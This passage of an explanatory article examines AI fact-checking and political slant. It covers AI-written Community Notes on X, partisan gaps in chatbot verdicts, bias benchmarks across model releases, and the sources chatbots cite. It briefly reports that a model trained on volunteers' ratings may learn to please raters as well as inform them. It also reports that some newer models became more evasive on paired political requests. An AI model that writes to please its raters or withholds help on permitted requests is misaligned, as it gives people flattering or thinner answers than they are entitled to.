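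Li and Bakker analysed the 108,169 individual ratings, scoring each from 0 for not helpful to 100 for helpful. Raters near the political centre scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human ones, and left-leaning raters did much the same. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was only about 1 point. Li and Bakker say that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, which somewhat overstates the result for right-leaning raters. But AI notes did at least as well as human notes with every group, and raters praised them more often for neutral language and sources.

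The researchers then compared the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on the same post. The AI notes again scored higher on average. They also met the standard for display slightly more often (2.4 percent versus 1.9 percent), but that difference could be due to chance.

The program's advantage was clearest on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. This fits the evidence view, although the program also chose which posts to write about and could skip those where it found too little evidence, whereas a chatbot usually has to answer when asked directly.

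People might find a note helpful because it is calm and clearly written, even if it is inaccurate, and Li and Bakker didn't have experts check whether the notes were true. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, 97 percent were entirely accurate. That is somewhat reassuring, but the result may not carry over to AI-written notes about politics.

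AI programs now write a large share of the notes that X users see. They wrote an average of 11 percent of displayed notes in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. In June 2026, a single program wrote 52 percent. It wrote 41 percent of proposed notes, so its notes were more likely than average to be displayed, and they needed only 22 percent of all ratings. Miller and colleagues, who describe the program, work for SpaceXAI, the company that built it.

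Much of that success comes from being selective. The program predicts which posts are likely to earn a displayed note. Two versions of Grok, one specially trained on Community Notes data, write up to three drafts each. Other models reject weak drafts, and the program can delete published notes that get poor ratings. These steps make the program good at producing notes that people with different views will accept, but its success doesn't show how accurate Grok would be if it had to answer every question. A model trained on volunteers' ratings may also learn to write notes that please the volunteers as well as inform them.

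The volunteers catch some bad mistakes. The Columbia Journalism Review found many AI-written notes that were wrong or missed important context. One said that an incident in September 2025 happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended, apparently because the model didn't account for his second term. The volunteers kept that note off the site.

Volunteers' checking is slow, however, and reaches few posts. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3 percent of the posts that people asked Grok about ever displayed a note, and the typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first request. Volunteers may also be losing interest. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok arrived on X than earlier trends would have predicted. If chatbots draw volunteers away, more people will rely on answers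 that nobody has reviewed.

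## Political slant in verdicts and sources

Grok and Perplexity often disagree about individual posts on X, but Renault and colleagues found that both were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. This gap could reflect bias in the chatbots or more falsehoods from Republicans, so it can't show on its own whether more capable models are more even-handed.

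### Three explanations for the same gap

A model may rate one party's claims false more often because people in that party make more false claims. It may also be slanted, rating weak claims from one party as true and sound claims from the other as false. That slant may come from the news sites it retrieves or from the fact-checkers' verdicts it was trained on.

Suppose a model checks 100 claims from Party A and 100 from Party B, and rates 30 of A's claims and 50 of B's as false. Each row of the table describes a situation that would produce those numbers.

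| Explanation | Claims that really are false (A, B) | Claims fact-checkers call false (A, B) | Claims the model calls false (A, B) | Model's match with fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model favours A | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 30, 50 | 90 percent |
| B makes more false claims | 30, 50 | 30, 50 | 30, 50 | 100 percent |
| The model copies slanted fact-checks | 40, 40 | 30, 50 | 30, 50 | 100 percent |

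The model that favours A misses ten of A's false claims and wrongly rejects ten of B's true ones. Comparing its answers with accurate fact-checks would reveal those 20 errors. The model that copies slanted fact-checks also makes 20 errors, but gets a perfect score because the answer key contains the same errors. A model could therefore score highly on PolitiFact's claims and still have a slant that PolitiFact's editors share.

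Fact-checkers can also create a gap between A and B through the claims they choose to check. If they pick B's most doubtful statements and a mix of A's, their archive will contain more false claims from B even if every verdict is correct. A model trained on that archive might be more likely to rate B's claims false.

Researchers could test for favouritism by giving a model the same claim twice and changing only the speaker's party. To tell a real difference in the parties' accuracy from a slant the model has inherited, they need a judge of accuracy that both parties have reason to accept.

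### Evidence of a real difference

Community Notes comes close to such a judge, because a note needs support from raters who usually disagree. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) covers English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Of the 19,569 notes that raters judged helpful, 70 percent were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats, although Democrats posted more on X.

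Two differences of similar size produced this ratio. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, which could partly reflect the politics of the people who write notes. But raters also found 10.4 percent of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful, compared with 6.8 percent of those on Democrats' posts. Bias among note-writers doesn't easily explain the second difference, because raters should be less likely to find a note helpful if it only expresses a partisan grudge.

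This is good evidence that at least part of the gap in chatbots' verdicts on X is real. It's weaker evidence about politicians' speeches, since most people who post on X are not politicians. It also doesn't justify a model rating a particular claim as less credible because a Republican made it.

If the difference is real, even a neutral checker will produce unequal results. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, an earlier study by some of the same researchers made this point about social media companies' penalties. Even if the rules were fair, conservative users may have faced more account suspensions because they shared more misinformation. Forcing equal results could make a fact-checker less accurate. If B makes more false claims, as in the second row of the table, a model that called 40 claims from each party false would make at least 20 errors.

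### Models trained to prefer the truth

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) shows how hard it is to separate truthfulness from political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that its developer can reinforce the good ones. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets on science, Wikipedia facts, everyday facts and questions that tend to draw false answers. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

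The researchers used three sizes of model, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with each of the four datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The larger models usually leaned further left.

The datasets contained very little about politics, and the researchers had removed what they found. They also tested whether the models were reacting to phrasing that false statements and right-leaning statements might share. A simple program based only on short word sequences showed a similar lean for the dataset of everyday facts, which other language models had written, but not for the other three datasets. The researchers could not identify the cause.

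The models trained on true statements leaned left most strongly on labour unions, while right-leaning statements did better on the death penalty. Both topics involve factual questions, but people disagree about them largely because of their values. These results don't fit very well with one possible explanation for the left lean, that the left is more often right about the facts, for instance on climate change. The models may have learned associations between political views and other kinds of text before the researchers began training them.

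These models were small even by 2024 standards, and they scored statements rather than checking claims. But 2025 tests of larger models found a similar pattern. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an official-style voting quiz, with German parties' positions. The models leaned towards left-wing parties, and the larger ones leaned most strongly. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) had models judge the tone of sentences about politicians. The large Qwen and Llama models gave far-right and right-leaning politicians more negative ratings than the small versions did.

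Across 20 issues, *IssueBench* (2025) also found that every model it covered leaned towards Democratic voters' positions, but its results can't show why. None of these tests measured verdicts. A model can lean towards one party's tax policy and still check both parties' tax figures correctly, as a good human fact-checker does. But the tests don't support the idea that models become neutral just by getting larger.

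### Consistency scores that rose and fell

If models become more even-handed as they become more capable, each new generation should treat the left and the right more alike. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, using models released over several years. They compiled 50 pairs of subjects, one from the left and one from the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to describe how good or bad each subject was, using five forms of request, including "Argue that" and "Tell me evidence that supports".

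Another language model graded the answers in two ways. For sentiment consistency, it compared the two answers in each pair for differences in framing, such as caveats on only one side. For helpfulness consistency, it scored each answer separately on whether it gave the user something substantial. The headline score is the average of the two.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
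|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4 percent | 52.4 percent | 40.4 percent |
| o3 | 34.7 percent | 87.2 percent | 61.0 percent |
| GPT-5 | 42.6 percent | 86.8 percent | 64.7 percent |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.9 percent | 72.3 percent | 52.1 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4 percent | 50.8 percent | 43.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 percent | 76.3 percent | 57.2 percent |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6 percent | 24.4 percent | 36.5 percent |
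| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 percent | 64.3 percent | 51.8 percent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 percent | 87.6 percent | 67.5 percent |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 percent | 71.5 percent | 48.4 percent |

OpenAI's average score fell by almost 22 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, then rose by 14 with GPT-5.5. But more than four-fifths of the fall, and nine-tenths of the recovery, came from helpfulness, which is half of the score and doesn't measure the gap between the sides. A model that refused every request about both Obama and Reagan would get a very low helpfulness score without favouring either. GPT-5.2 seems mostly to have been more evasive than GPT-5, with a smaller change in how evenly it framed the two sides.

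Grok's fall in sentiment consistency, from 47 percent in Grok 4.1 Fast to 25 percent in Grok 4.3, is more worrying because it means the newer model's framing of the two sides differed more. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest sentiment consistency of any commercial model in the test, partly because it said so little, but it also had the lowest helpfulness score.

The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-5.5 averaged 57 percent when it graded itself and 46 percent when DeepSeek V4 Pro graded it. A difference of a few points between two releases therefore means little, but the large swings at OpenAI and xAI are hard to explain by the choice of grader alone.

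### Why consistency is not accuracy

A fact-checker should give two politicians different verdicts if one misquotes a budget total and the other quotes it correctly. Phan and colleagues' test rewards a model for treating paired subjects alike, which is fair only if the evidence about them is similar. A model could lose points for accurately reporting stronger evidence of one subject's failings than of the other's.

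A model could also do well on the test by inventing equally flattering achievements for Obama and Reagan, since the comparison of framing would show little bias. The test also rewards models for following requests to argue one side, which a fact-checker would have good reason to refuse.

Even so, the test can detect bias that checks of individual facts would miss. When asked how bad Christianity was, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms. When asked the same about Islam, it first declined to make a blanket attack and instead pointed to particular movements and governments. Each answer might be defensible alone. A chatbot could treat two parties' contested claims in the same uneven way.

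### How developers test and train for even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that also uses paired requests, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One pair, for example, is a request to defend the Democrats' healthcare policies and a request to defend the Republicans'. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

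| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 percent |
| Grok 4 | 96 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 percent |
| GPT-5 | 89 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 percent |

Letting the Claude models reason at length did not significantly improve their scores. Later, more capable models showed no clear improvement either. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and the stronger Fable 5 both performed much like its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. However, earlier scores were already around 95 percent, so there may have been little improvement left for this kind of test to detect.

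Anthropic trains Claude directly for even-handedness by rewarding answers that fit a written set of traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. It also puts instructions about political balance in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation. When Phan and colleagues tried these instructions on Claude models, the framing became more balanced but the answers became less helpful, so the average score barely changed.

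For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and amplifying the user's anger. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. All the models did worst on emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal wording made their answers more biased than strongly conservative wording did.

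Phan and colleagues' test gives different results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests on which models are fairest. The reasoning model o3 had a worse bias score than the older GPT-4o on OpenAI's test, but did much better than GPT-4o on both halves of Phan and colleagues' score. Grok 4 scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test and averaged 50.5 percent on Phan and colleagues' test. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and a company can choose a definition that makes its own models look good.

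Both companies' tests leave out important parts of fact-checking. Anthropic's test doesn't check whether two equally detailed answers are equally accurate. OpenAI's test excludes web search and the choice of sources, which strongly affect what a chatbot says about a new claim.

### What critics want

Conservative critics in the United States have had government support. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), a July 2025 executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, but it wasn't clear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign on the issue.

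Other critics worry more about political pressure on chatbots than about the models' existing lean. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had shifted notably as politics in Washington changed. It warns that pushing chatbots to the right to please officials would undermine trust in them. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left-wing lean is unavoidable in models trained to follow the usual safety goals.

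Evidence from training counts against the claim of inevitability. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts to give balanced and useful answers. Its average score rose from 36 to 78 percent, higher than any commercial model that they tested. On Anthropic's set of paired requests, which wasn't used in training, its score rose from 82 to 98 percent. Its policy preferences also moved towards the centre. The training made the model much more even-handed on these tests without making it larger.

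*NewsBench* argues that AI companies are badly placed to grade themselves, an objection that people on either side could share. The paper comes from Forum AI, which builds outside evaluations and so has its own interest in the argument. But its method is useful because it grades source quality, factual accuracy and neutral framing separately, so a developer can't use a good score for neutral framing to hide poor sources or factual errors.

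### The sources that chatbots choose

A model with no political slant of its own can still give slanted answers if it draws on slanted sources. OpenAI's search models cited mostly left-leaning sources in DeVerna and colleagues' test, but the skew varies between companies. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), left-leaning outlets made up 26 percent of the news citations from Google's models, 24 percent from Perplexity's and 15 percent from OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets made up about 1 percent or less for each company. Most of the remaining citations went to outlets near the centre.

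The skew isn't always to the left. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a system that answered questions in Iceland. Of the system's citations to news outlets with known audiences, 57 percent went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The system never cited the public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. An outlet's audience is only a rough guide to an article's slant, but the result shows that the direction of the skew can depend on the country and the search system.

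Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, recorded which sources five models used before the American midterm elections. They asked the models about all 35 Senate races every day for 18 days. Most pairs of models had fewer than 10 percent of their sources in common when asked the same question on the same day.

Almost a fifth of GPT's citations were to candidates' own campaign websites, which Claude almost never cited. A campaign site is a good source for what a candidate promises, but a poor one for whether the candidate's claims are true. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government sites, which would often be better for checking those claims.

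Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. A chatbot needs reporting to answer questions about a Senate race, and its search system will tend to find the outlets that did that reporting, even if its owner wants it to challenge the mainstream press.

Some of a source's slant may survive when a model summarises it. According to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), when AI summarised neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 percent of the summaries leaned right and 1 percent leaned left. For neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6 percent of the summaries leaned left and almost none leaned right. The articles may have differed in ways that the first rating missed. The direction also varied by topic, and summaries of neutral articles on immigration and abortion were more likely to shift left than right.

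### Who trusts which chatbot

People already choose AI fact-checkers along party lines. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok to check posts on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. People in both parties were more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts. This also affects how many Republican posts the chatbots rate as inaccurate.

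Knowing which chatbot wrote a fact-check can also affect how people respond to it. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity generally made people's beliefs more accurate. But Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity had no such effect.

In one experiment by He and colleagues, participants chose between a chatbot that used left-leaning outlets and one that used right-leaning outlets. 89 percent of liberals and three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If chatbots differ in accuracy, people who choose by politics may end up with the less accurate one.

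### A choice more than a limit of capability

The experiments by He and colleagues also offer a rare comparison using a single model. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 but had different outlets and political instructions. Across the two experiments, the left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88 to 91 percent of the true headlines, and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent. The gap was smaller for false headlines.

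This doesn't prove that the right-leaning outlets were less accurate. The researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking sites and most of the true ones from Reuters and the Associated Press, so a chatbot whose outlets covered the same stories in a similar way would have had an advantage. Both chatbots also had to consult fact-checkers where possible, which may have narrowed the gap. Both used the same underlying model, so the difference can't come from the model's capability.

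Together with the retrained Qwen model and the swings between releases, this suggests that political slant results mainly from developers' choices. Developers decide what to reward in training, which sites a search tool favours and whose verdicts count as correct. They may not intend the slant, and Fulay and colleagues' experiment shows that even training on plain facts can produce it.

Greater capability can still make a model fairer on particular claims. A model that doesn't know a budget figure may judge a claim about it by the speaker's reputation, while one that can find and read the budget doesn't need to. But a more capable model can also make a slanted answer more persuasive, so developers shouldn't assume that slant will disappear as models improve. They could test for it and report how often a model rejects true claims and accepts false ones from each party, using claims on which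 reviewers from both parties agree.
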